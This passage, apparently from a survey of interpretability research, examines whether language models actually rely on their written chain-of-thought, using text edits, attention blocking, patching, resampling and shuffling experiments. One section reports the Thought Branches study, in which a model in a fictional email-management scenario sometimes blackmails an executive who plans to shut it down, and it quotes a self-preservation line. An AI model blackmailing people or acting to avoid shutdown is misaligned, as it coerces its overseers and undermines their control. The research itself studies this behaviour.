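On GSM8K, NLDD was 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On logic problems about made-up creatures, it was 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5, in the same order, although all three models answered at least 99% of the problems correctly. Ye and colleagues conclude from the negative value that Gemma had worked out its answer in advance and that the reasoning distracted it. But an effect as large as −52.5 shows that the text did influence Gemma's confidence. The negative value may also be partly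 due to the corruption itself. Their example changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and this denial might make "False" more likely even where "False" is correct.

NLDD is also limited in arithmetic because it uses only the first token of the answer. If a model splits numbers into digits, 18 and 16 both begin with "1", so NLDD could miss a change from one to the other.

Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption has the greatest effect, and place it 70–85% of the way through the text. Their results vary more widely, with the peak at step 5 or 6 of 8 in arithmetic but at the last of 16 steps for two of the three models in the logic problems. They acknowledge that a low value at one step may mean that the earlier steps were already sufficient, because their design cuts off everything after the change.

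Jia and Mu found the opposite trend. Changes a quarter of the way through the text led to wrong answers in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for changes three quarters of the way through. The two designs measure different things. When the model continues writing after the change, an early error can spread through many later steps. When it must answer at once, a step matters only if the model can already use it to answer.

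### Deleting one sentence at a time

Testing every sentence separately can take a lot of computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that takes less because the model doesn't write anything new. AttriCoT splits the question and the output into units, such as sentences, deletes one unit and runs the model once over what remains. That run gives the probability of every later unit, so it shows how the deletion affects each of them.

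The method then fits a linear model for each output unit $t$:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau) + \gamma_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the average log probability of the tokens in unit $t$, and $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is deleted. Each $x_s$ is a unit of the question, and each $y_\tau$ is an earlier unit of the output. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the importance scores, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. If "9 × 2 = 18" has an average log probability of −0.1 in the full text and −1.3 without "9 left", the score of "9 left" for that line is 1.2. In the standard version, which deletes one unit at a time, an unpenalised fit gives exactly this difference. The linear model adds information only when some runs delete two units together.

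A question with 5 units and an output with 95 therefore takes 100 runs, plus one for the original text. To check the scores, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked units and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. Across four models and five sets of questions, AttriCoT almost always did better than the attention-masking method from *Thought Anchors*, and much better than asking a language model to rank the sentences. The check somewhat favours AttriCoT because both use the same kind of deletion.

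The scores also show that the models relied on the question most at the start of the text, less while they developed their reasoning, and more again in the middle to late part. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer they have reached, but have not yet tested this.

Deleting one sentence at a time gives misleading results when two sentences state the same fact. If a text contains both "9 left" and "so she sells 9 eggs", deleting either one has almost no effect because the model can still use the other, so both score about zero. Deleting both might make the answer much less likely, and that difference would indicate redundancy. An extended version of AttriCoT adds as many random two-unit deletions as there are units. With 100 units, it would test 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so a given pair has only about a 2% chance of being tested.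 It is safer to search the text for repetitions of the fact and remove or change them all.

AttriCoT keeps the later sentences fixed and measures whether the model would still be likely to write those exact words without an earlier sentence. This is narrower than measuring the effect on the answer, because the model might take a different path to the same answer or to another one, and the method would not detect this.

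### Resampling from a sentence onward

Seeing those other paths requires having the model write the rest again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had models continue many times from the same point and compared the outcomes. Their main example is a fictional scenario in which the model manages a company's email. The model learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmails him. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 texts that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence.

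They measured a sentence's importance by comparing the outcomes when the sentence was present with those when the model wrote something different in its place. They quantified the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of outcomes have the same proportions.

Repetition is a problem here too, because a model may omit an idea at one point and write it a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues look for the closest match to the original sentence in each new continuation. If the match is similar enough, they resample from that point, and repeat this until the idea no longer returns. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

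Before this correction, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. Afterwards, sentences in which the model planned the blackmail stood out, while statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, 0.002 corresponds to a shift from 50% to about 53%. The self-preservation statements also disappeared after one to four rounds. They had little influence on the decision, but something like self-preservation could still have affected it without appearing in the text.

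Macar and colleagues also tested whether it matters who writes the replacement. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives. They wrote some of these themselves, took some from other texts, and got the rest by resampling the model at the point of insertion. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely, while the effects of the other sentences clustered around zero. The table shows how often the next few words continued as if nothing had been inserted.

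| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail scenario | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different text | 27.6% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten change could therefore make the reasoning seem less influential than it is. The content of the sentences may explain part of the difference between handwritten and resampled changes. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responded directly to the idea before it, while the handwritten ones included general remarks such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this". An experimenter can recognise an unsuitable edit by an abrupt transition like this, by high perplexity, or by an effect that largely disappears with handwritten sentences and returns with resampled ones.

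The order was reversed in mathematics, where models ignored handwritten sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. This supports making simple number changes in arithmetic, as Zhu and colleagues did, but not in texts about decisions.

Resampling also takes a lot of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, the model must write 10,000 continuations for a text of 100 sentences, while AttriCoT needs about 100 runs, in which the model writes nothing. Resampling can also only test changes that the model sometimes makes by itself. If a model never writes "8 left" in the egg problem, the experimenter has to insert the 8.

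## Testing the route inside the network

An experimenter can also leave the reasoning text unchanged and intervene on how the model processes it. This avoids a weakness of many text edits, which give the model sentences it would never have written. But it requires access to the model's internal computation, so outside researchers can do it only with models whose weights are public. The two main methods are attention blocking, which stops some positions from attending to others, and patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with those from another.

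### Blocking a written number

Attention blocking sets the attention scores of chosen earlier positions to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later positions. It cuts only the chosen connections, whereas removing a head stops that head from copying anything.

If an experimenter blocks the "9" for the head in the egg example, softmax redistributes its weight over the other three tokens:

| Token | Weight before | Weight after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
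|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9" (written by the model) | 0.895 | 0 | 8.05 | 0 |
| "16" (question) | 0.045 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 6.76 |
| "2" (question) | 0.045 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| First token | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The output falls from about 8.85 to about 7.6. The head still copies information, but most of it now comes from the 16. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be the missing 9 or the 16's much larger share.

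The experimenter could instead set the weight of the "9" to zero after the softmax and leave the other weights unchanged. This avoids boosting the 16, but the output then shrinks to about 0.8, which may be just as unusual for the layers above. Either way, the test needs a control in which the experimenter blocks an equally long piece of text that shouldn't matter.

### Which sentences matter most

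*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied three methods to the same 20 reasoning texts to find out which sentences have the most influence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote the texts for 10 mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Each problem had one text that led to the correct answer and one that didn't. The texts averaged 144 sentences.

The first method was an earlier version of the resampling test that Macar and colleagues used on the blackmail scenario. It compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept a given sentence with those from up to 100 in which the model had replaced it with one that clearly differed in meaning.

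Sentences in which the model made a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step changed the answers most. Calculations and recalled facts had less effect. But when Bogdan and colleagues made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. A calculation supplies a number that an immediate answer needs, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation almost inevitable.

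For the second method, Bogdan and colleagues measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, which they call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. They identify receiver heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated with its kurtosis on the other half (r = .67), so the same heads tended to concentrate their attention across problems. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also attended to similar sentences, with an average correlation of .60 between pairs of heads, compared with .45 for randomly chosen heads. These 16 heads attended most to sentences involving planning, doubt or checking, and little to calculations.

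The evidence that the model needs its receiver heads is modest. With all 1,920 attention heads, the model solved 64.1% of a separate set of problems. Removing 128 receiver heads made no clear difference. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy to 27.7%, while removing 512 other heads, matched by layer, lowered it to 37.3%. The difference between these two results is statistically significant, but both come from a model missing more than a quarter of its heads. A sentence's position in the text also affects how much attention it gets, because later sentences share attention with more earlier ones.

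In the third method, attention blocking, Bogdan and colleagues stopped all later positions from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer, without changing the text. They then measured how far the predicted probabilities at each later token moved from their normal values and averaged the results by sentence to get a score for every pair of sentences.

Resampling can also produce such a score, by measuring how much more often a later sentence appears, in the same or similar words, when the earlier one is present. The two sets of scores agreed only weakly. Their Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged .20 over all pairs and .34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 texts.

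The methods should disagree somewhat because they measure different effects. Suppose a plan leads to a calculation and the calculation leads to a conclusion. If the model replaces the plan, it may never write the calculation, and the conclusion changes. If an experimenter blocks the plan, the calculation remains in the text and can still support the conclusion. Resampling therefore measures a sentence's total influence, while blocking measures only its direct influence. The two measures should be closer for neighbouring sentences, as the higher correlation suggests.

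Random variation in the resampled texts also lowers the correlation. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement substantial under these conditions, but it is too weak to make the score for any single pair reliable. They also acknowledge that blocking makes the model process information unlike anything in its training.

### The leading zero

One of the 20 texts shows how the methods complement each other. The problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three.

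The model first wrote that the answer was 20. In sentence 12 it suggested checking for a leading zero, and in sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal. Up to sentence 12, resampled continuations became steadily less likely to end in the correct answer. Sentence 13 reversed this trend and had more influence than any other sentence in the text. When the model wrote a different sentence there, the outcome depended on the new plan. One continuation that also began by converting to decimal reached the correct answer, while one that began by writing the first digit as 0110 did not. Making the model answer right after sentence 13 would not have revealed that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

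The model then calculated that the number is 419,430 in decimal, which needs 19 binary digits. It wrote that this conflicted with its earlier answer, repeated the calculation, and wrote in sentence 66 that perhaps leading zeros don't count. Blocking sentence 12 markedly changed the predictions for sentence 66, more than 50 sentences later. This makes sense because the model first mentioned a leading zero in sentence 12. Blocking the line with the result 419,430 similarly affected the sentence in which the model confirmed that result.

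Bogdan and colleagues do not include sentence 13 among the long-range links they single out from the blocking results. A likely reason is that once the model had done the conversion, later sentences could use the result without attending to the plan.

### How blocked information can still get through

Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later positions from attending to each sentence. If an experimenter blocks only the answer position, information from the sentence can still reach it through a position in between. In "9 left", for example, the position of "left" can attend to the "9" in one layer, and the answer position can attend to "left" in the next.

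Abhinandan and colleagues explain their own blocking results in this way. In the experiment with questions about pictures, they blocked the answer position's attention in all 36 text layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and measured the change in accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items:

| Blocked from the answer position | Question before the picture | Question after the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 points | −5.6 points |
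| Picture | −9.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Random text of the same length as the question | +0.4 points | −0.8 points |

With the question after the picture, blocking the question lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. It may have kept the rest because tokens between the question and the answer, including an instruction to reply with yes or no, could still attend to the question and pass its content on. Similarly, the zero for the picture doesn't mean that the model didn't use it. The model needs the picture to answer a question about it, but the question's positions had already attended to the picture.

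Blocking attention to random text had almost no effect, so the larger drops must come from the specific text the experimenters blocked, not from blocking itself. But the size of a drop shows only how much direct attention from the answer position to the blocked text contributed. The total influence of that text may be much larger.

Blocking every later position from attending to the "9" closes the indirect route, but it doesn't remove words the model wrote because of the 9. If the text continues with "9 × 2 = 18", the model can copy the 18 when it answers. To test "9 left" by blocking, an experimenter therefore has to ask for the answer right after it, or let the model write the following lines with the block in place.

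### Patching the reasoning out

Patching can show whether the answer needs the hidden states at the reasoning positions. To test this, an experimenter replaces them with hidden states from a run without reasoning. Patching can also show whether a hidden state from the reasoning is enough to produce the answer, which an experimenter tests by putting that state into a run without reasoning.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, use the first kind of patch to calculate a mediation score. They run the model on a prompt that contains reasoning and a fixed answer, and record the log probability of the answer. They then replace the hidden states at the reasoning positions in one layer or a few neighbouring ones, and record how far the log probability drops. This drop is $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$. As a control, they replace the same number of hidden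 states at random positions outside the reasoning, which gives $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$. If the answer becomes more likely, they count the drop as zero. The score is

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

where CMI stands for CoT-mediated influence. (A small minimum value in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If patching the reasoning lowers the log probability by 3 and the control lowers it by 1, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. The researchers call 1 − CMI the bypass score.

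They first tried this on eight items with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and averaged each score over the layers:

| Type of item | Scores |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.080, 0.000, 0.125 |
| Logic | 0.367, 0.564, 0.000 |
| Question answering | 0.000, 0.000 |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that answers often bypass the reasoning, especially in question answering. Two items are far too few to support this conclusion. The highest score, 0.564, came from a single logic item with a wrong answer.

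The formula also makes low scores hard to interpret. If patching the reasoning lowers the log probability by 5 and the control lowers it by 6, the score is zero even though the first drop is large. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues report large control drops for one of the question-answering items and for the logic item that scored zero, so the model may be sensitive to any patch on those items. High scores can also mislead, since a drop of 0.01 with no control drop gives a score of 1.

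Averaging over layers can also hide an effect. The arithmetic item with an average score of 0.080 reached 1.0 in at least one layer. A patch in a late layer may do little because later positions have already attended to the reasoning in the layers below.

The revised version of the paper adds models and questions. It reports very low scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with none above 0.01 for ten questions that each had a true and a false answer. But the prompts contained no reasoning between the cue "Let's think step by step" and the final answer, so these scores can't show that a model ignored its reasoning.

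According to the revised paper, the replacement states come from the same token positions in the run without reasoning, where the answer directly follows the question. If the software worked as described, some of these states would come from the answer itself, and patching them in could make the answer more likely instead of less. The score would then be zero no matter how much the reasoning contributed.

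The prompts for 20 GSM8K problems did contain worked solutions. Scores for DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, ranged from 0 to 0.868 and averaged about 0.37, with five at zero. This is better evidence that reliance on the text varies from problem to problem, although the solutions came from the dataset rather than the model, and the concern about the replacement states still applies.

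### Patching the reasoning in

Mehrafarin and colleagues used the second kind of patch, moving single hidden states from worked GSM8K solutions into runs that asked for only the answer. At least one patch led to the correct answer on 99.7% of the problems with Qwen 2.5 7B and 99.5% with Llama 3.1 8B.

These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. A solution of 200 tokens allowed around 3,200 patches in Llama. If each attempt independently had only a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 3,200 would succeed would be 99.8%. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a success rate over all attempts is weak evidence about any single hidden state.

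The control with random vectors was part of a test in which Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and rotated each one by different amounts while keeping its length. At a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, where 1 means the same direction, 82.5% still worked. The share fell to 67.0% at 0.5, 33.3% at 0.25 and 20.7% for the random vectors. This steady decline is good evidence that the patches' content contributes to their effect.

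But this control doesn't show how many of the problems random vectors could solve with as many attempts. Each of the 100 problems had about 650 successful patches on average. If a fifth of these still worked with random vectors, random vectors might also solve a large share of the problems at least once.

Testing one fixed location across all the problems gives a more useful result. When the model had room to write a longer reply, the best single combination of layer and relative position in the first quarter of the solution produced the correct answer for 71% to 80% of the problems. The best combination in any later quarter produced it for at most 24%. The researchers chose these locations using the same problems, which raises the figures somewhat, but thousands of attempts per problem can't explain the 71% success rate.

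Judging by the replies, the early patches may do little more than restart the model's reasoning. When a patch led the model to write out full reasoning, 62.5% of the answers were correct. When the model wrote only a number and at most a few words, 10.8% were correct, hardly more than the 8.7% without any patch. One example problem asks how many fruits George has if he has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The original solution wrongly gave 29 pears. After a patch from the word "find", the model wrote a new solution with 290 pears and a total of 490 fruits.

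In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) patched smaller parts of the hidden states. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Transferring a small set of features from a run with reasoning to one without significantly raised the log probability of the correct answer on GSM8K in Pythia-2.8B, but had no reliable effect in Pythia-70M. They also compared the chosen features with random ones and found that the useful information was spread widely beyond the highest-ranked features. Log probability is a more sensitive measure than the number of correct answers, but an increase doesn't mean that the model would have solved the problem.

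### When the intervention changes the mechanism

All these tests assume that the model works the same way during the intervention as it does normally. Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026) that this assumption can fail. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers, using 256 reasoning texts that differed only in their numbers. For 111 + 435, the text first adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

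The first test was an ordinary text edit that changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30". A model that uses this line should write 641 next. The model followed the altered number in 39.3% of cases on average across five different steps, and in only 21.1% of cases for the step in this example. These results could mean that the model mostly does not use its written sums.

Kang and colleagues then made the same change inside the network by patching one layer at a time. When they patched a layer from 5 to 19, the model usually gave the result that fitted the altered number. When they patched an earlier or later layer, it usually gave the original result. They suggest that a change in the early layers leaves the model time to detect the inconsistency and draw on other information, while a change in the late layers comes after the model has settled on its output.

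To test this explanation, they recorded the attention weights from 20 other addition problems and imposed them on the model while it processed the altered text. This works because the texts differ only in their numbers. The table shows how often the model followed the altered number:

| Attention weights | Followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Taken from altered texts | 14.7% |
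| Taken from unaltered texts | 73.3% |

When the model's normal attention weights were imposed, the altered number determined the result in most cases. Weights from altered texts had no such effect, so imposing fixed weights can't by itself explain the increase. Altering the number therefore seems to shift attention away from it, which makes the text look less influential than it normally is.

The altered text, "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =", still contains the correct 511 just before the edit. A model that writes 541 may have used that 511 from its own earlier reasoning, so an unchanged result doesn't prove that it used the direct route. The experiment also covers only simple addition, and a similar pattern appeared in only a few other steps, mostly less clearly.

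Kang and colleagues compare the shift to self-repair, in which other components take over when researchers disable one. They also cite research on the opposite error, in which patching activates a normally dormant pathway and makes an unimportant hidden state look important. Some of the successful patches on GSM8K could be such cases. Patching shows what a hidden state can make the model do, which may differ from the state's effect during ordinary reasoning.

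### Combining text edits and blocking

Text edits and blocking have different weaknesses, so an experimenter can learn more by using both on the same sentence than by using either alone, though each test needs its own control. In the egg problem, the experimenter would change "9 left" to "8 left" in one test, and in the other would keep the "9" but block all later positions from attending to it.

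| | Blocking the positions changes the answer | Blocking the positions doesn't change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the words changes the answer | The answer depends on the words, and the model reads them at these positions. This is the route through the text. | The model uses the words when it can read them, but can reach the same answer without them. It may fall back on the direct route or find the information elsewhere in the text. |
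| Editing the words doesn't change the answer | The positions matter but the edited words don't. The hidden states may carry information from the question, the model may have repaired the edit, or blocking may have disrupted it. | Neither test shows any influence. The answer may bypass this text, or another sentence may supply the same information. |

The evidence that a model uses its written reasoning is strongest when editing that reasoning produces the predicted answer. If changing "9 left" to "8 left" changes the answer from 18 dollars to 16, and blocking attention to the original "9" makes 18 less likely, the model has almost certainly used the written number.

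An experimenter who relies on blocking alone can easily miss the model falling back on the direct route. With the "9" blocked, the model can subtract 3 and 4 from 16 again and still answer 18, although it would have answered 16 if the text had said "8 left". To check for this, the experimenter can also block the 16, the 3 and the 4. If 18 becomes unlikely only when both the written number and the question's numbers are blocked, either source is enough for the model to reach 18. If 18 remains likely with both blocked, the result has probably reached another position before the block took effect, or the text states it again.

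If only blocking changes the answer, the hidden states may carry information that the words don't express, as in Brauer and colleagues' rows of dots. An experimenter can test this as they did, by patching in hidden states from another question. To test for repair, the experimenter can repeat the text edit using attention weights from an unaltered run, as Kang and colleagues did, and check whether the answer now follows the edit.

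If neither intervention changes the answer, the same fact may appear elsewhere in the text. The experimenter has good reason to think the answer doesn't depend on the written 9 only if it stays the same after they change or block every statement of that fact.

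## When only part of the text matters, or none of its wording

A text can help a model answer even when its stated reasoning contributes nothing. In arithmetic, a model may copy the last number of a solution without using the steps above it. On some questions, a row of dots before the answer raises accuracy, although dots state no reasoning. Deleting the text lowers accuracy in both cases, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model used the reasoning.

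### Copying the last number

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested how three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B) get from a finished solution to an answer. The questions came from the first 500 test problems of GSM8K, and Liu counted only those that the model could solve by itself. Liu gave each model a worked solution followed by a marker that introduces the answer, and the model had to write the answer immediately. The table shows Liu's changes applied to the egg problem, with the share of correct answers over all the problems tested.

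| Solution supplied | Example | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18 | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Every number wrong | 20 − 2 − 5 = 11, 11 × 3 = 13 | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Every number wrong except the answer | 20 − 2 − 5 = 11, 11 × 3 = 18 | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Correct steps, wrong answer | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 13 | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
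| No solution | | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Qwen answered correctly every time when the text gave the right final answer, even though all the steps were wrong. When all the steps were right but the final answer was wrong, Qwen did no better than with every number wrong, and in 92.4% of cases it gave the wrong number from the text. Llama behaved almost identically. Gemma's results are harder to interpret because the inserted text didn't fit the conversation format it expects, which lowered its accuracy even with unaltered solutions.

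Removing the wrong number raised Qwen's accuracy from 7.6% to 39.9%. The model could therefore make some use of the correct steps, but didn't when a number was already in the answer's place. About three quarters of the shortened solutions needed only one more operation to reach the answer. Qwen answered 45.1% of these correctly and 22.5% of the rest. Liu leaves open whether copying suppresses the calculation or just outcompetes it.

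The few words next to a final number have a large effect on whether the models copy it, even though the steps of the argument have almost none. In another test, Liu added a wrong number after a complete and correct solution. When the words "the answer is" introduced the number, Qwen copied it in 89.3% of cases and Llama in 87.7%. The rates fell to 44.8% and 26.0% when the number stood alone, and were 20.6% and 33.9% when it followed the word "Note".

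Liu also looked for the attention heads responsible for the copying. Removing the five heads in Llama that attended most to the answer lowered accuracy from 99% to 79%, while removing random heads made no difference. None of the 21 wrong answers was a plain copy, and 14 were two or three times the correct number, which suggests the model had switched from copying to calculating. In Qwen, the copying was spread over more heads, and halving accuracy required removing 17.

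### Reading a solution and writing one

All these tests start from a finished solution. The solution already contains the 18, and the marker shows where the final answer goes, so copying the 18 is sensible, just as it would be for a person transferring the result of a completed calculation to an answer box.

When a model writes the solution itself, it has to produce the 18 for the first time, and it may well use the 9 and the 2 to do so. The 9 would then be an indirect cause of the answer, like the 169 in the triangle problem. Qwen had solved all of these problems by writing a solution, but it solved only 10.6% of them without one, so the writing contributed a great deal. Liu makes no claim about what the model computes while writing.

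Zhu and colleagues' experiment with altered carries supports this distinction. When a model as small as Qwen could continue the calculation, it usually used the false number. A small model can therefore depend on each step while it is writing a solution, but on little more than the last number once the solution is complete.

Liu also let the three models write freely. Their final answers matched the last number in their reasoning 96–97% of the time, and 90.5–95.7% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu argues that a model that computed the answer before writing it down would spread its errors over other numbers. This doesn't follow, because a model that miscalculates in the last step and then reports the result would produce the same match.

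Three results together show that a model is copying its answer from the last number in its reasoning. The answer stays the same when every number except the last is wrong, it follows the last number when only that number is wrong, and accuracy partly recovers when that wrong number is removed. In such a model, altering an early step but leaving the last line in place won't change the answer, whether or not that step mattered when the model wrote the reasoning.

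### Larger models and other tasks

Copying becomes more selective in larger models. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 1.0% when every number was wrong and 95.0% when only the answer was kept, so the model still needed the correct answer in the text. But it copied a wrong number added after the correct solution in only 9.5% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 4.5% to 31.7% of cases, depending on how the wrong number was chosen.

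Llama-3.1-8B also depended more on the steps than the 1-billion-parameter version did. Its accuracy was 19.6 points lower with only the answer kept than with the whole solution, while the smaller model's fell by less than one point. The comparison covers only two models, and Liu treats it as preliminary. Training for reasoning changed the behaviour less than size did. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters still copied wrong numbers that had been added 70.6% of the time.

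If models rely on a number at the end, shuffling the steps should do more damage on tasks whose answers aren't numbers. Liu tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions with three options each, where guessing gives 33.3%:

| Task | Order of steps | Qwen (1.5B) | Llama (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | Original | 89.5% | 43.1% |
| | Shuffled | 39.5% | 9.2% |
| Tracking swapped objects | Original | 88.7% | 71.9% |
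| | Shuffled | 58.5% | 35.9% |

On GSM8K, by contrast, shuffling the steps kept 68% of the solution's benefit for Qwen and 83% for Llama. Most of the loss came from moving the answer away from the end. When Liu kept the answer line last and shuffled only the other lines, accuracy stayed within a point of its level with the original order.

The results for swapped objects make sense because each line gives an arrangement that holds only until the next swap, so a reader who doesn't know which line is last can't tell where an object ended up. But the tasks differ from GSM8K in more than the form of their answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the missing number is the cause.

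### Shuffled steps

Earlier studies had already suggested that the order or correctness of reasoning might matter little. In *Text and Patterns* (2022), Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found that the worked examples in a prompt helped mainly through their form, and that much of their factual content was unnecessary. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), Wang, Min and colleagues reported that examples with invalid reasoning steps kept much of the benefit of valid ones. But a worked example about another problem can show a model what kind of text to write even if its steps are wrong, so these findings don't show how a model uses the reasoning it writes about the question it is answering.

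Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, altered the models' own reasoning and worked with much larger models. Each model wrote out its reasoning, and the experimenters then shuffled the text and made the model answer immediately. This table gives accuracy on competition mathematics and on programming problems:

| Reasoning supplied | OLMo-3.1-32B, maths | GPT-OSS-120B, maths | DeepSeek-V3.1, maths | OLMo-3.1-32B, code | GPT-OSS-120B, code | DeepSeek-V3.1, code |
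|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% | 55.9% | 50.3% | 63.5% |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% | 46.3% | 43.4% | 61.0% |
| Words shuffled | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% | 0.3% | 31.1% | 27.2% |
| None | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 7.6% | 21.8% | 0% |

Shuffling lines lowered scores by less than half a percentage point in mathematics, but OLMo lost almost 10 points in programming. The paper's claim that the loss is less than half a point in all domains therefore does not hold for programming. The larger loss is not surprising, because order matters in a program.

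The mathematical texts usually stated the answer, often several times, so a model may only need to find it. When the experimenters masked every occurrence of the correct answer, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. When they also shuffled the lines, it fell only to 71.3%. This is better evidence that line order matters little to the model, because it could no longer copy the answer.

Line order mattered more when all letters were masked along with the answer. Accuracy was then 68.1% with the lines in their original order and 51.8% with the lines shuffled. Words may let the model work out how the lines fit together without relying on their order. Masking the digits along with the answer reduced accuracy to zero.

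The larger models also resisted false answers. Chen, Liao and colleagues inserted "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, and GPT-OSS still answered 91.3% of the problems correctly. This agrees with Liu's results for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the tests are not equally hard. The number 123 was the same for every problem and unrelated to the calculation, whereas some of Liu's false answers differed from the true one by 1 and came right before the answer.

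This doesn't show that a model could have written its reasoning in any order. A shuffled text still contains the result of every step. A model needs the 9 from an earlier line before it can write "9 × 2 = 18", but once both lines exist, a reader can use either one regardless of their order.

### Short runs of words

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested how much the order of sentences and words matters in a rationale, a text that explains an answer. One model wrote the rationale, and a second model received it in its context and had to answer from it. In some of the eight pairings, both were the same model. Wang and Wei shuffled the rationale's sentences, its individual words, or blocks of a few consecutive words. In "she has nine eggs left", for example, a three-word block might preserve "nine eggs left", so that the number stays next to what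 it counts.

These are the results for one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and MATH-Hard, a set of open mathematics problems:

| Rationale supplied | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Unaltered | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Wang and Wei measure how much of the gap between shuffled words and shuffled sentences a block length closes:

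$$\text{GR}(n) = \frac{\text{Acc}(n) - \text{Acc}(\text{words})}{\text{Acc}(\text{sentences}) - \text{Acc}(\text{words})}$$

Here $\text{Acc}(n)$ is the accuracy with blocks of $n$ words. For three-word blocks on MMLU-Pro, this gives (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6), or about 0.63. In most settings, blocks of two or three words closed at least half of the gap, though mathematics often needed blocks of five.

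Several controls narrow down the explanation. Removing sentences that declared the answer made no measurable difference on two of three multiple-choice sets and lowered the score by about half a point on the third. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the model wasn't just using related vocabulary. When Wang and Wei shuffled the question instead of the rationale, the model needed much longer blocks to recover, which rules out a general tolerance for scrambled text.

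The experimenters took hidden states from a run with three-word blocks and patched them into a run with single words shuffled. In layers 4 to 12, this recovered most of the difference between the runs in the model's preference for the correct answer. The second and third positions in each block contributed more than the first. This fits the causal mask, because in "nine eggs left" the hidden states at "left" can draw on "nine" and "eggs", while "nine" follows whatever word the shuffling put before it.

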